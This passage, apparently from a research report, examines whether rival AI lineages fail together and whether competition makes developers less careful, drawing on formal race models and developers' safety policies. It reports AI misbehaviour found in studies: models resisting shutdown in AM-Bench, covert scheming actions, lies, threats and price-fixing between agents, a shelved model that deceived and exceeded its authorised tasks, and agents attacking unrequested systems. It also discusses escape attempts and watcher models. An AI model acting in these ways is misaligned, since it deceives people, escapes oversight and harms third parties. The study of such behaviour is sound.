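The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, and Spiro concluded that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

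These models are now several generations old, and their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were both right and at least 95% confident. Leaving these out raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This check covers the most obvious leaks, but it would miss outcomes that a model had only partly memorized, because the model would be less confident about them.

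The 0.77 figure should not be used as ρ in the formula for two models, because ρ there concerns failures that either happen or do not, while Spiro's errors vary in size and owe a good deal to luck. For example, two perfect forecasters asked about a series of fair coin tosses would both say 50% every time. Their errors would always be identical, giving a correlation of 1, even though neither had made a mistake. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the human figure comes from an earlier study that used different questions, so the two are not directly comparable.

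### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether exam results show that models are unusually alike. The paper reanalyses the two collections of exam answers from the 2025 study, which Garg also worked on. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, differences in difficulty alone can make unrelated models fail together. Jo and colleagues therefore estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, and calculated how often the models should agree given both. On Helm, this accounted for most of the excess agreement, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than expected.

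However, a question's difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so it depends on which models take the test. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed nearly independent, because any question they all missed counted as hard. Adding other developers' models, which got some of those questions right, revealed the failures that OpenAI's models shared. Failures common to all the models on Helm could be hidden in the same way. On HuggingFace, which has a wider range of models, some unexplained similarity remained, and it was related to where the models came from rather than the subjects they were good at.

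Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of models, the small open-weight ones. The average correlation between frontier models on the 400 pairs barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is decent evidence that difficulty does not explain all of the correlation, although what is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

A company that wants to know whether model B will catch model A's errors can ignore this dispute. It only needs to know how often both models fail together on the kind of work it does, because if both miss the hard cases, it is unprotected whatever the reason. The reason matters more to someone deciding whether to support another lineage, since training on different text helps only if the shared text caused the failures.

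*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of failure. Some failures depend on chance events during training, and a developer can reduce them by training again on the same data. Others occur because the data contain no example of some rare case, such as a small group of people who qualify for a loan. Every model trained on those data may then reject the same qualified person, and the developer can reduce such failures only by adding data. The theorem concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests that a new lineage trained on the usual public text will share the failures caused by gaps in that text.

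### Dangerous behaviour

The failures discussed so far are ordinary mistakes. A model might also pursue goals its developer did not intend, deceive people or resist control, and these failures may be more or less correlated across rival models than ordinary mistakes are. Rivals may all share such behaviour if it comes from methods that every developer uses, but they may not if it comes from a flaw in one developer's reinforcement learning.

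*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) cites tests in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, found covert actions, a sign of scheming, in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. But models differ greatly in how often they misbehave. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models from five developers into 35 simulated jobs. While doing routine tasks, each model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond improperly. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of runs, Grok 4.20 in 36%, GPT-5.5 in 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%.

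Two models cannot both misbehave in more runs than the better-behaved one does, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both have misbehaved in at most about 4% of runs, whatever their correlation. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find one sound model among several, but a lineage's good behaviour is not fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7% of the same tests, and GPT-5.4 in 12.5%. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants and found misbehaviour in 22% to 98% of cases, with model families showing opposite tendencies in two scenarios.

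The formula also ignores the possibility that one model's bad behaviour makes another's more likely. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 frontier models that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and could email one another. About 13% of the emails were misaligned, meaning that they contained lies, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to coordinate prices. The odds that a model's reply was misaligned were 1.65 times as high when the email it had received was misaligned, although Li and colleagues caution that this does not prove cause and effect.

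None of these studies tests whether one developer's model would report, ignore or join in serious misconduct by another's. They also measure behaviour in staged situations, where a model may misbehave without having any lasting goal of its own. ρ is therefore unknown for the failures that worry people most.

### One sound model or one bad one

Even a low ρ protects people only where one sound model is enough to prevent the harm, as when the payments company releases no code until a second model has approved it. It is no help against somebody who wants to make a weapon, because they can ask every model in turn and need only one to agree.

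For two models that each fail with probability *p*,

P(at least one fails) = 2*p* − P(both fail).

If each of two models has a failure probability *p* of 10%, the chance that at least one fails is 10% if they always fail together, 14.5% if the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, and 19% if they fail independently. For a given *p*, lowering the chance that both fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. With independent failures, the chance of at least one rises to 27% for three models and 41% for five.

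A sound model in the group may not help if people don't know which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen tried several programs that choose a model for each question, and they achieved at most about a tenth of the possible improvement. One sound model is much easier to benefit from when people can check its answer directly, as they can by running a program, or when a single objection is enough to stop the work.

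One model that tries to escape its developer's control is enough to cause harm, but a sound model might catch it. Suppose two lineages each have the same small chance of producing such a model, and each watches the other. Having two lineages roughly doubles the chance of an escape attempt, so the pair is safer than a single unwatched lineage only if a sound watcher would catch more than half of the attempts.

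## Why might more competitors mean less caution?

Rival developers can catch one another's mistakes, but competition can also rush them into making mistakes. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose its lead, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the reduced danger. This creates race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because rivals may finish first. In most of the mathematical models that economists and philosophers have built of this pressure, adding a competitor usually makes it worse. Several are used to calculate a catastrophe probability, the chance that an AI developed by any competitor causes a disaster that harms everyone. These figures depend on each model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

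### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ is low, teams differ little in ability, so a team can easily overtake the others by skimping on safety.

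Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = μ/(*en*), and therefore

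P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ = *e* = 1, the probability is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

The number of teams affects only the loss a team expects from cutting corners, ε/*n*. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to build the AI, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI dangerous.

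The outcome is worse when each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, with the figures at μ = *e* = 1 rising to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. That lead is smaller on average when there are more teams. However, a newcomer that ranks third or lower does not change the lead, so in this version a lineage well behind the frontier would not make the leader less careful.

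Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the probability of catastrophe is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. A team with one rival takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5, while a team with four rivals does so only if its capability is at least 3. The winner is below this threshold 14% of the time with two teams and 24% with five. But with five teams the winner is usually only slightly below it, so the average risk it takes in those cases is one in six, compared with one in three with two teams.

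This exception applies only when ability matters much more than risk-taking, and the danger is then already small. At μ = 3, the danger is twice as high with five teams (16.7%) as with two (8.3%). Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a budget between speed and safety, rather than choosing directly how safe to be. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

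In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes each firm devote a larger share to speed. Suppose two firms with 50 processors each use half of them for speed and half for safety. If four firms with 25 processors each used 70% for speed, the industry would still have 100 processors, but the number used for speed would rise from 50 to 70 and the number left for safety would fall from 50 to 30. These numbers only illustrate the form of the model's result. With more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

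A firm can also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only while the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though the danger is so great that the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the market, so while the others continue, it may as well stay and hope to win.

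Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

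Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project. Such a project would add a competitor, and probably a lineage, but it would put safety before speed, and private firms would respond by taking more care. So newcomers are not always harmful in the model. The model is also less informative about a newcomer that brings its own investors and processors, because the total pool of resources then grows.

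### What a month of delay is worth

Neither of these models predicts how long a race would last. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories as they advance from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. If a lab advances more slowly, safety researchers know more by the time it reaches each new level of capability.

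Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the danger avoided by delaying one more month. *V* is the resulting reduction in cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

1. With *N* equal labs, each lab's models account for 1/*N* of the industry's danger. A month's delay by one lab therefore avoids only *V*/*N*.
2. The month costs the lab *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also makes the lab less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). If the prize is a fraction π of everything the labs stand to gain, the worse odds cost the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
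3. The lab accepts the month only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear. With Gan's values of *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and, for three labs, π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule slowed every lab equally, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground and the whole reduction in danger would count.

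| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability | Duration | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A fifth lab adds nothing here because four labs already spend all they can on capability.

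The direction of Gan's result is more believable than its size, because the inputs are scenario assumptions. The 75% chance that three labs cause a catastrophe, the 18 months and the number of labs all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capability and set κ to produce that result. Halving κ lowers the three-lab catastrophe probability to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. Starting from 25% instead of 75% lowers the three-lab hurdle to 1.7%.

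Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the common-rule pace, the others would cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise by one firm would slow its rivals.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

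If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals. Sharing would also make it harder to keep lineages separate, because labs that all build on the same findings would probably end up with much the same models.

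### Does a newcomer add danger of its own?

The table assumes that each lab carries 1/*N* of the danger. This simplification is odd, because adding a fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous at any given pace. Gan used it to isolate the effect on incentives, and also calculated a variant in which each lab carries the same danger however many labs there are.

In that variant the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, about 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each one therefore does slightly less capability research as more join, because a head start adds less to its chance of winning when it has more rivals. Total risk still rises because there are more dangerous projects. Five labs face the same hurdle as two and work at the same pace, so the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as high. Gan found that risk rose with every added lab from one to five, but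 did not prove that it always must.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models developers who each choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past an unknown limit they cause a catastrophe. A single developer would be fairly careful. Two are the worst case, and further developers make the outcome safer, provided that none of them values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion from the model with a fixed pool of resources, which Polborn co-wrote a year later.

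This happens for the same reason that Gan's labs slow down when there are more than three of them. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer. In one of Polborn's numerical examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. His formula then gives a catastrophe probability of 6.7% for two developers and 6.1% for three.

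It matters who the third developer is, because in this model every developer ends up matching the most reckless one. If the third valued winning twice as much as the other two, the probability would be 11.1%.

Polborn's result also depends on all developers sharing one unknown limit. If the limit is high enough, they are all safe, and if it is not, any one of them would have caused the catastrophe. Their failures are therefore perfectly correlated, so a newcomer that is no more reckless than the rest doesn't make disaster more likely. If lineages have different flaws, each has its own unknown limit, and Gan's variant, in which the dangers add up, is the better model.

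### When two firms can pace themselves

Rivals do not always race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

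Let λ be the steady rate of danger that would make racing worth as much to the firms as the changing danger they actually face. There are two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Racing brings each of them more extra profit than the danger costs.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can pace themselves, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even a firm whose rival always raced would gain by slowing down for a while.

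Between the cut-offs, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. λ is 0.9, between the two, so either outcome could last.

Greater danger makes it easier for firms to cooperate, because they have more to lose. Faster progress in safety also helps, because firms give up less by keeping to its pace. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm that can hide its newest models for several months can build up a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, firms may keep to the pace of safety only if they can't hide new models for long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, access to companies'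 unreleased models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found it dangerous for teams to know how close their rivals are. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives a team a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up if it expects its rivals to find out.

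Pacing would probably be harder with more firms, because each would have more rivals to watch and any one of them could restart the race. However, Fudenberg and Koh considered only two firms.

### Similar models and early release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the effect of similarity. Two firms each have a new AI that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its AI now, or test it privately and decide later. If only one firm releases early and its AI turns out to be safe, that firm keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other enters.

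Suppose that the tests are perfect, so waiting would avoid all the danger. An early release can still pay, but only if both AIs are safe. If the early firm's AI is unsafe, it has to withdraw it, and if the rival's is unsafe, there is no competitor to have a head start over. When later profits count as much as present ones, the gain from going first is

P(both safe) × (*k* − ½).

For example, suppose each AI has a 30% chance of being safe, a safe release earns the firm 1, an unsafe one loses it 0.5, and *k* is 70%. A firm that releases early and alone has an expected immediate loss of 0.05 (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05). If both firms release early, they share the market, and each has an expected immediate loss of 0.025.

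If the two technologies are unrelated, both are safe 9% of the time, and the gain from going first is 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018, less than either loss, so both firms wait. If the technologies are so alike that they are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 30% of the time. The gain is 0.06, more than either loss, so both firms release early, even though both would be better off waiting. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.039, and each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.

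Real diversity might therefore make the race less intense, but only if firms differ in whether their models are safe. Leading models' ordinary mistakes are strongly correlated, which suggests the effect may be modest at present.

Similar technologies can also make firms too slow to release their AI. If tests are unreliable, a firm can learn whether its own AI is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each may then wait for the other to release first, even when their joint profits would be higher if both released early. But in the cases where Choi and colleagues found a race, greater similarity made the race more likely.

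### Is there a prize for winning?

Nearly all of these results hold only if the winner gains substantially at the others' expense. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 makes five uninformed teams with μ = 1 take full precautions. In Gan's model, if arriving early did not affect who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe with three labs would be 12% instead of 75%.

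The prize explains only part of that difference. If Gan instead keeps the prize and makes each lab count all the danger that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, so the prize's share of the gap between racing and a common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Gan puts that share at 91% in one order and 39% in the other, for an average of 65%. In the version that starts from a 25% catastrophe probability, the average is only 44%.

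Winning the race may matter less than developers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Leading models have also overtaken one another within weeks in 2026, which suggests that being first does not secure a lasting lead.

Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a more lasting advantage. The developer of a popular model can use data from its users to improve it, and people who have built their work around one model find it hard to switch. Most seriously, a developer with a better model can use it to speed up research, which could turn a lead of a few weeks into a much longer one. A race for such a lead would be closer to the winner-takes-all contests in the theoretical models.

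Developers could also agree in advance to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that, when no clear leader has emerged, such an agreement can in theory restore full safety in an existing race model and leave the firms better off. But each firm must want to join regardless of what the others do, and must trust them to pay if they win.

### Does safety slow developers down?

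Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from capability in their formal model, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the two compete for the same resources in theirs. Some safety work does take time from other research. But developers lose little by doing safety work that improves the product, even in a race, since customers will pay for an AI system that follows instructions and does not delete their files. The formal models apply to precautions that bring the developer no commercial benefit, such as delaying the release of a finished system to look for rare but disastrous behaviour.

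The value of caution also depends on how well developers would use the extra time. In Gan's model, a month's delay would have negative value if researchers learned nothing about safety during it, because the world would just be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. In that case, an extra competitor would do no harm by hurrying everyone along.

If safety research became more productive, the three labs would offset part of the benefit by spending more on capabilities. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. But they would raise their capability spending from 50% to 61%, and the probability would be 66%. Requiring them to spend 25% of their computing on safety, instead of 5%, would lower the probability to 54%, though faster research would again offset some of the benefit.

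### Who suffers the harm?

A developer that would suffer from a rival's disaster as much as from its own has less reason to hold back. In the most extreme model of this, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when players move, so the fear of being beaten dominates. Gan's model is less extreme because each of three labs still takes into account a third of the danger it adds.

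If a disaster instead harmed only the team that caused it, with nothing else changed, Armstrong and colleagues' model with uninformed teams would give *s* = 1 − *e* + μ/*n*. With five teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of a disaster would fall from 60% to 30%. A team would no longer gain by hurrying to get ahead of a dangerous rival, since that rival would hurt only itself. At the highest enmity the change would make no difference, because teams already consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

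A developer whose model writes faulty payment software may lose customers to a rival, so competition can encourage care. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had nothing to do with the developer. The argument that competitors make one another reckless is therefore strongest for catastrophes, where extra lineages are also least certain to help. Most AI failures fall somewhere between these two examples.

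Liability could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause others. Choi and colleagues calculate the payment that would make a firm's release decisions match what is best for society. If *D* is the total harm and customers gain *C* for every 1 the firm earns in profit, that payment is *D*/(1 + *C*). It is less than the full harm because the firm receives only part of the benefit. In their model this is enough for a monopolist, but two competing firms may still release too early to be first. Whatever payment the law sets, a company cannot pay more than it owns.

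## Do AI developers in fact cut safety work because of rivals?

Developers have weakened some of their safety commitments and cited their rivals as a reason. Yet in the autumn of 2026, two leading developers held models back even though they had many competitors. Nobody can test directly whether developers would take more care if there were fewer of them, so the evidence comes from a laboratory game and from what developers have said and done.

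### A race between two strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points right away. Against an opponent who played safe, for example, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a safe one earned 1. Races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each.

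Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. Its probability rose with the share of their moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, a player could score more on average by taking some risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move wins outright but has a 10% chance of a setback. That player averages about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize. But an opponent who responds with an unsafe move can draw level again.

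Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the patterns they reported came from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up a coincidence.

Players responded most clearly to their opponent's last move. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices.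 For players who had just made an unsafe move while their opponent played safe, the published estimates instead associate a bigger lead with slightly more unsafe play.

Every race had two players, so the experiment does not test whether more rivals make people less careful. An unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. The finding about opponents is still relevant because several AI developers have described similar responses to rivals in writing.

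### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. It replaced this policy with a much looser one in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the two for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main differences were:

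| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready | No commitment |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Showing that models able to automate AI research are safe enough | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |

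Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become more interested in growth than in safety rules, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Rivals feature more prominently in the policy itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from it saying that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

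A developer with no rivals would still face some of these problems. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean an expensive pause.

Competition clearly influenced the decision, but Anthropic gave up a promise about the future. Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguard. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause.

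### Clauses that depend on rivals

The old promise had always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar, requiring only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was firmer.

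Other developers have written similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 noted that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

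Clauses like Anthropic's and OpenAI's are more likely to apply when there are more rivals, because one careless developer is enough to trigger them. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that the clause applies is 20% with one rival and 67% with five. Developers well behind the frontier do not count until their models become dangerous enough. A frontier developer that relaxes its safeguards could in turn trigger a clause in another developer's policy.

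An extra rival can also raise standards. Anthropic has committed in its new policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It will also adopt some stronger safeguards if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

### Less time for tests

Developers seldom publish how long they spend testing a model, so there is little evidence about whether they have cut testing time. In the best-known case, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had just days to evaluate some new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. The newspaper linked this to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the number of days alone does not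 show how much testing anyone did.

Anthropic changed its schedule for a different reason. In 2024 it extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because the shorter deadline risked rushed, lower-quality work.

Rapid releases can also make a test less useful even if nobody shortens it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the models would help someone make a weapon. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A developer with no close rivals could more easily wait for the results before training its next model.

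### When developers held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

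This is good evidence that a developer in a close race will sometimes accept a delay. But customers dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back. The delay probably did OpenAI only modest harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and was again at or near the top of the rankings.

Anthropic's decision two months later is a better test of whether a developer will take precautions its customers have not asked for. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next models from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. No incident had forced the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against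 misuse, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has now begun to slow down alone, though so far only for weeks.

Competition can even encourage safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had attracted them. Once a few have, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the spread of safety policies gives it some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind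 adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. Williams and Freund worry that companies may copy the looser version just as readily.

In the summer of 2025, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. A single developer would have no rival to test its models or to draw recruits away from it.

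### Slowing everyone at once

A developer that slows down alone risks losing ground, so Amodei has proposed slowing all of them together. He gave two main reasons in September 2026. AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

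1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei expects some of that step to need government support.

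Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race made harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. If all developers slowed down together, the leader would tend to keep its lead. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it does not make a slowdown less useful.

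On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire independent auditors to assess them and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

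The accord is voluntary, and the companies had already taken or promised some of the same measures. The government may have been a greater obstacle to a stronger accord than the difficulty of getting six developers to agree. Earlier that day, Trump had promised not to limit AI development. The accord shows that six rivals can agree to audits, but we can't tell from it whether they could have agreed to slow down.

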